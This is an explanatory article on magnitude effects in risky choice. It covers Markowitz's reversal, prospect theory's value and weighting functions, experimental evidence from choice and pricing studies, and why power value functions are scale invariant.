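# Magnitude effects in risky choice and the rescaling of outcomes in utility models

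## What a gamble is worth and how stakes enter

In risky choice, a magnitude effect is a change in people's attitude to a gamble when all its prizes grow or shrink by the same factor and the odds stay the same. Someone who bets pocket change on a long shot may refuse the same odds when a fortune is at stake. The effect matters for mathematical models of such choices because some of the usual formulas cannot produce it and others produce far too much of it.

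The standard illustration comes from the American economist Harry Markowitz, who in 1952 described a series of choices between a sure sum and a one-in-ten chance of winning ten times that sum. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, by Scholten and Read, recounts what people told him. They preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to 10 cents for certain, but they preferred $1 million for certain to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. Their preference reversed as the stakes rose, although the odds and the ratio of the prize to the sure sum stayed the same. For losses, the pattern was the opposite. People would rather lose 10 cents for certain than run a one-in-ten risk of losing $1, but they would rather run a one-in-ten risk of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for certain.

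This evidence is thin. According to INFORMS's *Markowitz* (2024), a profile from the professional society for operations research, Markowitz asked only middle-income colleagues and admitted doing so unsystematically. His design, which keeps the odds fixed and varies only the amount of money, has lasted. Later experimenters who ran the series systematically found the pattern much more reliably for gains than for losses.

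### Expected value and certainty equivalent

The expected value (EV) of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million, and otherwise nothing, has an EV of 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million. Markowitz set the sure sum equal to the EV at every step, so a person who cared only about EV would be indifferent between the two. A person is usually called risk averse if they like a gamble less than its EV, and risk seeking if they like it more (Wakker, 2025, *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*). Markowitz's respondents were therefore risk seeking for small gains and large losses, and risk averse for large gains and small losses.

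A single choice of this kind shows only which option a person prefers. To measure how strong the preference is, an experimenter needs the certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose somebody would accept no less than 20 cents in place of the one-in-ten chance of $1, and no less than $300,000 in place of the one-in-ten chance of $10 million. Because the second gamble is ten million times larger, the two CEs are easier to compare once each is divided by its gamble's EV. The CE/EV ratio is 2 for the small gamble and 0.3 for the large one. For gains, a ratio above 1 means risk seeking and a ratio below 1 means risk aversion.

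For losses, a ratio of CE to EV above 1 indicates risk aversion, the reverse of its meaning for gains. For example, if a person would pay up to 15 cents to avoid a one-in-ten risk of losing $1, the CE is −15 cents and the EV is −10 cents, so the ratio is 1.5.

### Markowitz's explanation

When Markowitz wrote, economists explained choices under risk with expected utility theory. In this theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the larger total. Wakker explains that risk aversion is then equivalent to a concave utility curve, where each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. (On a convex curve, each adds more.) Someone whose curve is concave throughout would never choose a one-in-ten chance of $1 over a sure 10 cents. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had already tried in 1948 to explain why people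 both gamble and buy insurance by giving the curve a more complicated shape, without much empirical success.

Markowitz still multiplied utilities by plain probabilities, but he measured outcomes as gains and losses from a person's present wealth, where earlier writers had used total wealth. He also gave the utility curve three bends. It is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, and concave for small losses and convex for large ones. The third bend is at present wealth, where the curve changes from concave to convex.

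A little algebra shows why this works. Write v(x) for the value of gaining x, and let gaining nothing have a value of 0. The gamble beats the sure sum when

0.1 × v(10x) > v(x),

that is, when a tenfold rise in the prize raises its value more than tenfold. A convex stretch near zero does that for small sums. Further out, where the curve is concave and flattening, ten times the money brings much less than ten times the value, and the sure sum wins. Markowitz also assumed, according to an abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford, that utility has an upper and a lower bound. That assumption settles the top of the series by itself. If value cannot rise past some ceiling, v(10x) and v(x) are nearly equal once x is large enough, and nobody gives up a sure sum for a tenth of a chance at something barely better.

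### Prospect theory's two functions

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, also counts gains and losses from a reference point. But it divides the work between two functions. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the certainty equivalent solves

v(CE) = w(p) v(x).

The value function v turns amounts of money into subjective value. It is usually concave over gains and convex over losses, so the step from $0 to $100 feels larger than the step from $1,000 to $1,100, whether the money is won or lost. The probability weighting function w replaces the stated probability with a decision weight. It typically overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. Psychologists adopted this idea early, and Wakker traces it to a 1948 experiment by Preston and Baratta, which economists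 at the time mostly regarded as a misunderstanding of the theory.

In Markowitz's series the two functions pull in opposite directions. The gamble now beats the sure sum when

w(0.1) > v(x) / v(10x).

The right-hand side is 0.1 if the value function is a straight line, and it rises towards 1 as the curve flattens. With a decision weight of 0.2, twice the true probability, the choice depends on the stakes. For a sure 10 cents against a chance of $1, the curve might be almost straight and the right-hand side about 0.11, so the gamble is worth more. For a sure $1 million against a chance of $10 million, most people would find the larger sum much less than ten times as good. If the right-hand side is 0.6, the sure million is worth far more than the gamble. For losses, the same inequality implies the opposite choice. When the decision weight exceeds the right-hand side, the gamble is more painful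 than the sure loss, so people take the sure loss.

The left-hand side, w(0.1), is the same at every step of the series. In this theory, the value function must therefore account for any change in attitude that depends only on the stakes. Probability weighting can make a person favor long shots, but it does so equally at 10 cents and at $1 million.

Scholten and Read point out that Markowitz's theory and prospect theory make different predictions when the one-in-ten gamble is replaced with a coin toss for twice the sure sum. Markowitz's theory still implies risk seeking for small gains and risk aversion for large ones, because the convexity of his utility curve near zero favors the gamble at any probability. Prospect theory implies risk aversion for gains of any size, because w now underweights the one-half chance and the concave value function also favors the sure sum.

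The formula is this short only because the gamble has one non-zero prize. With two prizes, both gains, the modern version of the theory gives the better prize the weight w(p) and the worse one the remainder, 1 − w(p). Weighting each probability separately can make a model rank a plainly worse gamble above a better one. Wakker describes how economists noticed this almost as soon as the separate weights appeared in an economics journal. For a single prize, the 1979 and 1992 versions give the same answer.

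Several later models resemble prospect theory without sharing its exact form. It is reasonable to call a model prospect-theory-style if it values changes from a reference point and favours long shots when the outcomes are gains. The second criterion is included because Wakker judges risk seeking for unlikely gains too systematic to dismiss as noise. Neither criterion requires a weighting function. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, produce risk seeking for small-probability gains without one, by comparing each outcome with the gamble's expected value and transforming the difference nonlinearly. Markowitz's model meets the first criterion, but meets the second only when the stakes are small.

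### Changing the stakes and nothing else

The stakes of a gamble are the size of its outcomes, and raising them means multiplying every outcome by the same factor while keeping the probabilities fixed. A magnitude effect is a change in risk attitude when outcomes are scaled this way. The absence of a magnitude effect is called scale invariance. Under scale invariance, multiplying all outcomes by 1,000 also multiplies the certainty equivalent by 1,000, so the CE/EV ratio does not change.

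People gamble more readily for small gains ("peanuts") than for large ones, which researchers often call the peanuts effect. *The Magnitude and "Peanuts" Effects* (2018) defines it formally. Suppose a person is indifferent between a chance p of winning x and a smaller chance q of winning a larger prize y. The peanuts effect holds if multiplying both prizes by some k greater than 1 makes the person prefer the safer option, the chance p of kx. When p is 1, x is the certainty equivalent of the riskier gamble, and the definition means that the CE/EV ratio falls as the stakes rise. The article links the effect to disappointment, since missing out on a small prize hurts less than missing out on a large one and so gives people less reason to play safe.

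The same article gives a stricter definition from Schneider and Day, which requires people to switch from risk seeking to risk aversion as the prize grows, at every probability. Schneider and Day proved that the 1992 version of prospect theory cannot meet this standard, and the coin toss above suggests why. The weaker definition seems more useful for judging a model. A ratio that drops from 3 to 1.5 has halved, just like one that drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and it would be odd to count only the second as an effect of stakes because it passes 1.

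One can also raise a prize and cut its probability to match, so that the EV stays the same. This is easy to confuse with raising the stakes, but it changes both the prize and the probability. Chan and Toyoizumi use a series of this kind, with a prize of 1/p at probability p and hence an EV of 1 throughout. Such gambles are natural to study because a lottery ticket also offers a huge prize at tiny odds.

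Suppose a person has a linear value function and assigns decision weights of 0.2 to a one-in-ten chance and 0.002 to a one-in-10,000 chance.

| Gamble | EV | CE | CE/EV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of $10 | $1 | $2 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 chance of $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of $10,000 | $1 | $20 | 20 |

At fixed odds of one in ten, raising the prize from $10 to $10,000 leaves the ratio at 2, so this person shows no magnitude effect. At a fixed EV of $1, the same increase multiplies the ratio by ten, entirely because this person overweights the smaller probability. Someone who compared only the two gambles with an EV of $1 would wrongly conclude that larger prizes make this person more willing to take risks.

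If the value function is curved so that large sums bring less than proportional value, the ratio for the one-in-ten chance of $10,000 drops below 2, as the peanuts effect requires. The ratio for the one-in-10,000 chance also drops, perhaps from 20 to 12. A fixed-EV comparison would still show a rise, from about 2 to 12, which would hide the fall caused by the stakes. Evidence about stakes therefore has to come from comparisons at fixed probability, or from a model that separates the effects of stakes and probability.

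Size has the opposite effect on rewards that are certain but delayed, which people discount less steeply when they are larger.

A model can respond too little or too much to the size of the stakes. A scale-invariant model, like the person in the table, doesn't respond at all, so it misses the reversal in Markowitz's series however heavily it weights long shots. Chan and Toyoizumi report that their own model responds too strongly. They suggest rescaling a gamble's outcomes to the range from 0 to 1, computing utility there, and scaling the result back to money. By their account, this removes the magnitude effect completely, which leaves the model with the opposite fault. Can transforming outcomes before computing utility repair a model that mishandles stakes, and should the repair remove the effect entirely when people plainly treat $1 and $10 million differently?

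## Measuring how stakes change the value of a gamble

To measure a magnitude effect, an experimenter fixes a probability and offers gambles whose prizes differ by large factors, such as $2.50, $25 and $250. Participants either choose between each gamble and a sure sum or put a price on the gamble. The price serves as a certainty equivalent, so it gives a CE/EV ratio at each stake. When the ratio is plotted against the prize on logarithmic scales, the line is flat under scale invariance and falls under the peanuts effect. If the slope is −0.2, a tenfold rise in the prize multiplies the ratio by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63, so a gamble worth twice its EV at one stake is worth about 1.26 times its EV at ten times that stake.

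Choices between a gamble and its expected value (EV) would not reveal a fall in the ratio of certainty equivalent (CE) to EV from 3 to 1.1, because the person picks the gamble both times. An experimenter can measure the ratio more precisely with a list of choices between the gamble and a sure sum that rises from row to row. The CE lies between the last sum the person turns down and the first one they accept.

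The largest gamble that Scholten and Read used was a one-in-ten chance of $2.5 million, which no research budget could cover, even if only a few participants played for real. Experimenters who want very large stakes therefore use imaginary money, and those who pay usually stay within a narrow range. Whether the money is real can affect people's choices. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, describe two comparisons by Holt and Laury. In the first, people took more risks over gains when the money was imaginary. In the second, they were risk seeking over imaginary losses but roughly risk neutral over real ones.

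The experimenter must also decide whether each person sees all the stakes or only one level. Showing everyone all the stakes gives more statistical power but makes the study's purpose obvious. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2010) report in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects* that earlier researchers had conceded that such a visible change in the prize might hint to participants that their answers should change too. Using a separate group for each level removes this hint, but participants then have no larger or smaller stakes to compare with their own.

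### Choices against a sure sum

Hershey and Schoemaker ran the first systematic version of Markowitz's series in 1980. They set the probability at one in 100 and the sure sum at $1, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, so the matching prizes ran from $100 to $1 million. Scholten and Read report that most people gambled for the small gains and took the sure sum for the large ones. For losses, as Markowitz had said, most people did the reverse, accepting the small sure losses and gambling on the large ones, although the split was closer to 50/50 than for gains.

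Hogarth and Einhorn followed in 1990 with three studies at low, medium and high probabilities. The first used hypothetical sure sums of $2, $200 and $20,000, and the second used $1 and $10,000. The third paid real money, with sure sums of 10 cents and $10. For gains, larger stakes made people more cautious at every probability. At 10%, the preference for the gamble reversed in some of the data and only weakened in the rest. At 50% and 80%, the majority switched from the gamble to the sure thing as stakes rose. At 90%, most people already preferred the sure thing at small stakes, and that preference grew stronger at larger ones.

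Scholten and Read ran three experiments that were larger than those in the earlier reports and, unlike them, followed individuals through the series. They recruited adults through an online panel at the Yale School of Management and entered them in a draw for a $50 gift certificate, whatever they chose. In the first experiment, 189 people made six choices between a sure sum and a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. The sure sum rose tenfold at each step, from $0.25 to $25,000. In the second, 255 people made seven choices between a sure sum and a coin toss for double, up to a sure $250,000. In the third, 569 people made both series of choices, up to $250,000. All participants faced losses as well as gains.

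For gains, the share of people taking the sure sum rose steadily with the stakes and passed one half. In the first experiment, 75% of individuals switched from the gamble to the sure sum at some point in the series, as did 60% in the second. In the third, 62% switched for the one-in-ten gambles and 51% for the coin tosses. Scholten and Read had presented the stakes in rising order, as Markowitz did, which might have encouraged people to switch, but one group in the third experiment saw everything in random order and showed the same pattern.

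The coin-toss results are a problem for prospect theory in its usual form, which implies caution over gains at every stake. Only 1% of participants in the second experiment, and 2% in the third, were cautious for all gains and risk seeking for all losses. Markowitz's utility function, which is convex for small gains, fits the choices over gains better. Scholten and Read retain prospect theory by assuming that people overweight a probability of one half in this kind of task, though they acknowledge that other experiments suggest the opposite.

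### Losses scatter

The participants made similar choices about gains but differed on losses. The table shows the percentage of participants in each group. The first five rows cover those who switched from gambling to the safe option for gains.

| Behavior over losses | One in ten, first experiment | Coin toss, second experiment | One in ten, third experiment | Coin toss, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
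| Safe when small, gamble when large | 20 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| Gamble when small, safe when large | 16 | 31 | 16 | 25 |
| Always safe | 28 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Always gamble | 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| No clear pattern | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Different pattern for gains | 25 | 40 | 38 | 49 |

The first row shows the pattern Markowitz predicted, which at most about a fifth of participants fit. The table also overstates how many participants had a clear pattern. Scholten and Read first found that between 19% and 25% of participants had no clear pattern over losses, and then moved most of them to the pattern their choices most resembled. People also took longer to decide about losses, especially those who wavered.

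An average over these groups would describe very few people. In the one-in-ten series, the majority preferred the sure loss throughout, but that majority included some people who became bolder as the losses grew and others who became more timid, so the result does not show uniform caution. There were already signs of this in Hogarth and Einhorn's averages, where attitudes to losses moved towards risk seeking, away from it, or not at all, depending on the study and the probability.

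The scatter is partly systematic. In the third experiment, some people followed Markowitz's pattern in one series and always gambled in the other. Of these, 86% always gambled on the coin tosses and followed Markowitz's pattern when the chance was one in ten. Among those who always chose the safe option in one series and gambled only on small stakes in the other, 86% always chose the safe option at one in ten. Both shifts make sense if people overweight a one-in-ten chance more than an even one. A heavily overweighted chance of loss makes the gamble look worse, so more people pay to avoid it.

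Scholten and Read checked their questionnaire against an established result. They asked about $100 gains and losses at odds of 5% and 95%, and the answers followed the familiar pattern of risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and caution for likely gains and unlikely losses. The method can therefore detect a regularity in losses when there is one. The scatter could have large practical consequences. Scholten and Read drew illustrative curves for four of the groups and calculated what each would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10. The amounts ranged from $11 to $255.

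Researchers can therefore fit a model with one set of parameters to the average magnitude effect for gains, and it will have a fair chance of describing most people. For losses, there is no comparable average effect to fit, at least in choice data.

### Disappointment, regret and plain noise

In *Playing for peanuts*, Weber and Chapman (2005) asked why people gamble more readily when the stakes are low. Two possible causes are disappointment and regret. People feel disappointment when a gamble pays less than it might have, and regret when it pays less than the option they rejected would have. Someone who loses a gamble for $10 million after turning down a sure $1 million has reason to feel both.

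Neither emotion produces a magnitude effect merely by existing. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p, and a person values it at its EV minus the expected sting of losing:

CE = px − (1 − p) D(px).

Here D(px) is the disappointment, measured in money, of ending up px below expectation. If disappointment is proportional to the shortfall, so that D(px) = b × px, the CE/EV ratio is 1 − (1 − p)b at every stake. The ratio falls as stakes rise only if disappointment grows faster than the prize, for instance if falling $1,000 short hurts more than 100 times as much as falling $10 short. In this form the ratio also starts at 1 and can only go down, so something else, such as elation at winning or the overweighting of small chances, has to explain why people pay more than EV for low-stakes long shots.

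The same assumption fails for losses. A gamble that loses x with probability p has a CE of −px − p × D((1 − p)x), and dividing by the EV gives a ratio of 1 + D((1 − p)x)/x. If disappointment grows faster than the stakes, this ratio rises, so people should be more cautious over larger losses. Some of Scholten and Read's participants did become more cautious, but Markowitz's respondents and the majority in Hershey and Schoemaker's study became less so. Disappointment may well contribute to the effect for gains, but this simple version of the model cannot explain the results for both gains and losses.

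Weber and Chapman offered choices between two gambles. As Scholten and Read summarize the results, people were cautious over gains and risk seeking over losses at all stakes, and both tendencies were stronger at large stakes. Since neither option was safe, a special liking for certainty cannot be the whole explanation of the peanuts effect. The result may also slightly favor disappointment over regret as an explanation, because nobody could regret passing up a sure sum.

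Random error in choice could also explain a drift of this kind. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, study models in which a person compares the utilities of two options with some random error. In one example, a hypothetical chooser, Bob, has a power utility curve, which is scale invariant. Offered a sure $8 or a coin toss between $4 and $12, Bob takes the safe option 57% of the time. When every amount triples, he takes it 65% of the time. His certainty equivalents only triple along with the amounts, but the gap in utility between the two options more than doubles while the error stays the same, so he mistakenly chooses the gamble less often.

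Noise of this sort makes an existing majority larger, and Weber and Chapman's averages show this pattern for both gains and losses. It cannot change which option one person chooses more often, but it might change which option a group chooses more often if some people have strong preferences and others weak ones, which is why Scholten and Read's individual records matter. When most participants switch preference once, in the same direction, a constant attitude with constant noise explains their choices poorly.

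### Prices

Asking people to price a gamble avoids the problem of inferring preferences from majority choices, provided they state the price honestly. Most experimenters use a procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names the most they would pay for a gamble, and then a chance device draws a price. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the participant buys the gamble at the drawn price. Otherwise, no sale takes place. Overstating risks buying at too high a price, and understating risks missing a good deal, so participants do best by stating their true maximum. The procedure also works for selling.

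In *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives*, Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992) ran experiments in China, where their budget could fund larger stakes relative to participants' incomes. In the best-paid condition, participants earned three times their normal monthly income in two hours. Larger stakes changed their attitudes to risk by a statistically significant amount, but they still asked for far more than expected value (EV) to give up an unlikely gain. Some of that excess arose because they were asked for selling prices. Harbaugh and colleagues note that in a follow-up by Kachelmeier and Shehata, people offered much less to buy a gamble than they demanded to sell one. The change in the ratio of asking price to EV as stakes rise is therefore better evidence than the level of that ratio.

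Lefebvre and colleagues tested the effect on separate groups at the University of Lyon. One group valued a 10% chance of €10 and the other a 10% chance of €100, each through a list of 26 choices. The average CE/EV ratio was 1.66 for the small prize and 0.96 for the large one. With the small prize, 35 of 40 people were risk seeking, compared with 12 of 32 with the large one. In a second task, participants could invest in a project with a 6% to 7% chance of paying €4, or €40 in the high-stakes group. The ratio fell less in this task, from 1.88 to 1.52, and the difference was barely significant.

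Taken at face value, the averages give slopes of about −0.24 for the first task and −0.09 for the second. The two tasks differed in framing as well as in prize and probability, so it is hard to say why the first slope is more than twice as steep. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that utility is convex for very small sums, much as Markowitz assumed, and that even the tenfold stakes in the investment task fell partly within this convex range. Each participant saw only one prize level, so no one could have taken the change in prize as a hint.

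The most detailed pricing data come from *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), a working paper revised in 2024. The study had only 28 participants, all Columbia University students, but each priced hundreds of gambles. The prizes were $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70 and $22.20, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and awkward enough to discourage mental arithmetic. The probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%, and each gamble appeared as a gain and as a loss. Participants used a slider to set their willingness to pay (WTP) and saw every gamble eight times in random order. One randomly chosen answer counted for real money.

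At each probability, the average logarithm of WTP/EV fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the prize rose:

average log(WTP/EV) = α + β log(prize).

The slope β was always between 0 and −1 and was steepest for the least likely prizes. At a 20% chance, the fall was large enough to change people's attitude to risk, as they paid more than EV for the smallest gain and less than EV for the largest. They likewise paid more than EV to escape the smallest loss and less than EV to escape the largest, so the pattern was the same for gains and losses, unlike in the choice studies.

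Khaw and colleagues compared statistical models using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The best model has a sloping line for probabilities below 30% and a flat line at 30% or above. It is favored over a model with no stake effect by odds of about 50 to 1. But a model with a separate slope at every probability scores worse than the one with no stake effect, because most of those slopes add little. The evidence for a magnitude effect in this experiment therefore comes almost entirely from gambles with probabilities below 30%.

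Woodford's 2025 lecture slides, *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, add some reassurance. They repeat the findings with the same measures of fit and cite data on gains from Gonzalez and Wu, who used 15 prizes at each probability. Those data show the same roughly straight, falling line, with a change from risk seeking to risk aversion at probabilities of 10% and 25%. Pricing studies by Fehr-Duda and colleagues and by Bouchouicha and Vieider, which matter mostly for the choice of value function, also find more caution over larger gains.

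### An explanation from noisy numbers

Khaw and colleagues propose that people want to maximize their expected winnings but have only an imprecise impression of the numbers on the screen. They do not think that their participants disliked or enjoyed risk. When an impression is imprecise, it is sensible to rely partly on experience. If the prizes are usually around $12 and this one seems to be about $22, the best guess is somewhat below $22.

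The blur is logarithmic, which means that people confuse $10 with $11 about as easily as $100 with $110. The best guess at a prize X then works out, for a typical impression, as

M^(1−γ) × X^γ,

where M is the average prize the person expects. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the impression is sharper. With M at $12 and γ at 0.8, a prize of $5.55 counts as about $6.48 and a prize of $22.20 as about $19.63. The person then multiplies this guess by a similar guess at the probability. Since the bid grows in line with X^γ while the EV grows in line with X, the ratio of the two has a slope of −(1 − γ), here −0.2.

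The model can explain the steeper slopes for long shots if attention takes effort. People then give less attention to a prize they will probably not win, so their impression of it is vaguer, γ is lower and the line is steeper. They also estimate probabilities as closer to the middle than they are, so they act as if small chances were larger and large ones smaller. The model therefore produces something like prospect theory's weighting function without assuming one.

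Three results support this account. Bids for the same gamble varied most across repetitions at low probabilities, where the stake effect was also strongest. Participants who completed 640 gambles appeared to have less precise impressions than those who completed 400, as one would expect if they were tired. With three free parameters for the noise, the model fits the data better than every version of prospect theory that Khaw and colleagues tried, with odds of more than 17 billion to 1 in its favor.

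However, most of that success has little to do with stakes. Removing the noise in probabilities from the model gives odds of more than 10^166 to 1 against the reduced version. Removing the noise in amounts, the only part of the model that produces a magnitude effect, gives odds of only 21 to 1 against.

Lefebvre and colleagues' experiment poses another difficulty for the model, because the ratio fell from 1.66 to 0.96 when the prizes were ten times larger. If people judge a prize against the prizes they have come to expect in the session, a group that sees only large prizes should expect large prizes. M and the best guess would then rise tenfold along with X, and the ratio should stay about the same. Participants may have brought their expectations from everyday life, where €100 is a lot to win in half an hour, but then the model needs to explain when the laboratory resets expectations and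 when it doesn't. The account also applies to sums that are small beside a person's wealth, whereas people can prefer a sure $1 million to a chance at $10 million without having a blurred impression of the larger prize.

### Why choices and prices disagree

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reported nearly the opposite result from an earlier experiment. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure sum, and how often they gambled depended on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, regardless of the absolute amounts. Two other teams replicated this scale invariance with similar designs. Scholten and Read also used choices, but most of their participants reversed their preference as the stakes rose.

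Differences in the range of stakes may explain much of the conflict. The table shows how different slopes change the CE/EV ratio as the stakes grow. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the original ratio.

| Slope | Stakes × 4 | Stakes × 100 | Stakes × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| −0.1 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

With a slope of −0.05, a ratio of 1.5 falls to 1.4 over a fourfold range of stakes, a change that a laboratory experiment could easily miss. Over the 100,000-fold range in Scholten and Read's first experiment, the ratio falls to 0.84 and the preference reverses. This would also explain why Khaw and colleagues' pricing data show no reliable stake effect for even chances, while Scholten and Read's coin tosses do. With a slope of −0.25, however, somebody who values a one-in-ten chance of $2.50 at twice its EV would sell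 a one-in-ten chance of $250,000 for about $2,800. That price seems too low, which is a reason not to extend a slope far beyond the stakes that produced it.

The 2021 experiment also used only one probability, which makes it a weak test if the magnitude effect occurs mainly at low probabilities. However, its result weakens the explanation that constant noise produced Weber and Chapman's data. If noise were constant, people's choices should have become more consistent as the amounts grew. In the 2021 experiment they did not, apparently because the noise grew with the stakes.

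Imaginary money seems a less likely explanation. When Hogarth and Einhorn's participants played for real money, they became more cautious as gains increased over a hundredfold range. In *Attitudes toward risk*, Binswanger (1981) offered 330 people in six Indian villages real gambles, the best of which had an expected payoff above an unskilled worker's monthly income. The teaching site EconPort reports that nearly a third of the villagers were close to risk neutral or risk seeking when payoffs were small, but almost none were when payoffs were large. The villagers chose among gambles rather than pricing them. Relative risk aversion fell in the same study, but economists define that measure over total wealth, and it differs from the CE/EV ratio. Imaginary money may still affect how willing people are to gamble at any given stake, and for losses it may determine the sign of the magnitude effect.

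The way people are asked to value a gamble affects the risk preferences they show. Harbaugh and colleagues had 128 students both price and choose among the same real gambles, which carried a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20. When students named prices, they were risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. When they chose between each gamble and its expected value, their choices looked random. The difference remained after students compared all their answers side by side and had a chance to revise them. Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that pricing is harder than choosing, and that mental strain exaggerates people's biases.

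Khaw and colleagues' theory gives a more specific reason, and it applies to stakes. In a choice, the sure sum is also a number on a screen, so the person's impression of it is blurred and drifts towards the average too. Large prizes shrink, but so do the large sure sums beside them, and the two distortions can cancel. Someone setting a price has no such number to misjudge. They move the slider until a bid feels right, and the shrinkage of the prize goes straight into the bid. The theory links the two slopes by

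1 + β(price) = γ × (1 + β(choice)),

where γ now measures how sharply people perceive the sure sum. If choices are perfectly scale invariant and γ is 0.8, prices still have a slope of −0.2. If choices have a slope of −0.05, prices have one of −0.24. Exact cancellation requires special conditions, so the theory allows a weak magnitude effect in choices, which is what a reversal over a very wide range would need.

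Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people which of two customers to target with a promotion when each sale paid either 30 or 100 units. The size of the payoff changed the pattern of choices in 66% of the problems, and in 74% when participants could also see the odds of each total. With about 20 people per problem, many such changes would occur by chance. Among those who did not see the odds, higher payoffs shifted choices slightly towards the less variable option, as expected, but a threefold range of payoffs without certainty equivalents is not enough to estimate the size of the effect.

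Anyone fitting a model to these results must decide whether to predict prices or choices, because a slope that fits one will probably not fit the other. Harbaugh and colleagues compared the two methods at a single stake, and the studies with wide ranges of stakes used only one method each. Khaw and colleagues' theory predicts the size of the gap between prices and choices at large stakes, but these studies have not measured it.

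## Testing and fitting value functions across stakes

A modeler can check whether a formula predicts a magnitude effect without collecting any data. The modeler computes a gamble's certainty equivalent (CE), multiplies every outcome by the same factor, and computes the CE again. If the model is scale-invariant, the CE always grows by exactly that factor, so the model predicts no magnitude effect.

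The value function that researchers use most often passes, so it produces no magnitude effect. It is a power function, v(x) = x^a for gains, with a between 0 and 1. If a gamble has outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with decision weights π₁, π₂ and so on, its CE solves

CE^a = π₁x₁^a + π₂x₂^a + …

With a power value function x^a, multiplying every outcome by k multiplies the gamble's value by k^a. Because k^a × CE^a = (k × CE)^a, the certainty equivalent (CE) is also multiplied by k.

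The proof works for any decision weights that stay the same when the stakes change. The weights in standard prospect theory meet this condition because they depend only on the probabilities and the order of the outcomes.

The same argument applies to losses, where the function has its own exponent, b. For gambles that mix gains and losses, a and b must be equal for preferences to stay the same as the stakes change. If a is larger, raising the stakes multiplies the value of gains by more than the value of losses, so a bet that someone turns down at $10 may become attractive at $10,000. A modeler who estimates the two exponents separately can therefore introduce a magnitude effect for mixed gambles by accident.

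Only a power value function satisfies scale invariance, as Tversky and Kahneman (1992) note in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Suppose a gamble offers a single prize X, and let r be its certainty equivalent as a share of X. Scale invariance requires v(rX)/v(X) to be the same for every X. As the probability of winning goes from 0 to 1, r takes every value from 0 to 1, and only a power function keeps v(rX)/v(X) the same at every X for each of those values.

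Tversky and Kahneman also ran the test on 25 graduate students, eliciting CEs for imaginary money and plotting each one as a share of the prize. They judged scale invariance to be a good approximation, with a slight tendency for the CEs of gains to grow more slowly than the stakes. But such a plot makes differences at low probabilities look small. The median CE for a 10% chance was 18% of a $50 prize and 10% of a $200 prize. These points are close together on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the CE/EV ratio is almost halved. The table gives the ratios that their medians imply for gains.

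| Chance of winning | Smaller prize | CE/EV ratio | Larger prize | CE/EV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | 5.0 | $400 | 3.0 |
| 10% | $50 | 1.8 | $200 | 1.0 |
| 50% | $50 | 0.84 | $200 | 0.76 |
| 90% | $50 | 0.82 | $200 | 0.73 |
| 99% | $200 | 0.95 | $400 | 0.95 |

With so few participants, any single row is weak evidence, but the ratio falls most where the chance of winning is small, as it did in the pricing experiments with real money. For losses, the medians follow no consistent pattern. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.15 at a 10% chance and rises from 1.5 to 3.5 at a 1% chance.

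### Falling elasticity

In Markowitz's series, a 10% chance of 10x beats a sure x when w(0.1) is greater than v(x)/v(10x). If v is a power function with exponent a, that ratio is 10^−a at every stake. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, with their median estimate for gains, gives a w(0.1) of about 0.186. A person with that weight takes the gamble at every stake if a is above 0.73 and at none if it is below.

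For the preference to reverse, as Scholten and Read show, there must be some m greater than 1 for which

v(x)/v(10x) < w(0.1) < v(mx)/v(10mx).

A tenfold increase in money must therefore multiply value by less at large stakes than at small ones. Economists express this with the elasticity of the value function, the percentage rise in value for a 1% rise in the outcome:

ε(x) = x v′(x)/v(x).

The power function v(x) = x^a has a constant elasticity of a, but Markowitz's reversal requires an elasticity that falls as outcomes grow. If the value function is also concave, v(x)/v(10x) is never below 0.1, so the person must overweight the small probability.

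A concave value function need not have falling elasticity. The curve x^0.88 is concave, but its elasticity is constant. The curve x^0.3 + x^0.7 is also concave, and its elasticity rises from 0.3 towards 0.7 as x grows, because the second term dominates when x is large. Scholten and Read use a curve of this type to describe people who gamble when losses are small but accept a sure loss when the stakes are large. They use a curve with falling elasticity for people who do the opposite.

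Elasticity also determines how steeply the CE/EV ratio falls. Suppose a single prize X rises by 1%. The value of the gamble then rises by ε(X)%, and the CE must rise by ε(X)/ε(CE)% to match it. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the CE/EV ratio against the prize is therefore

slope = ε(X)/ε(CE) − 1.

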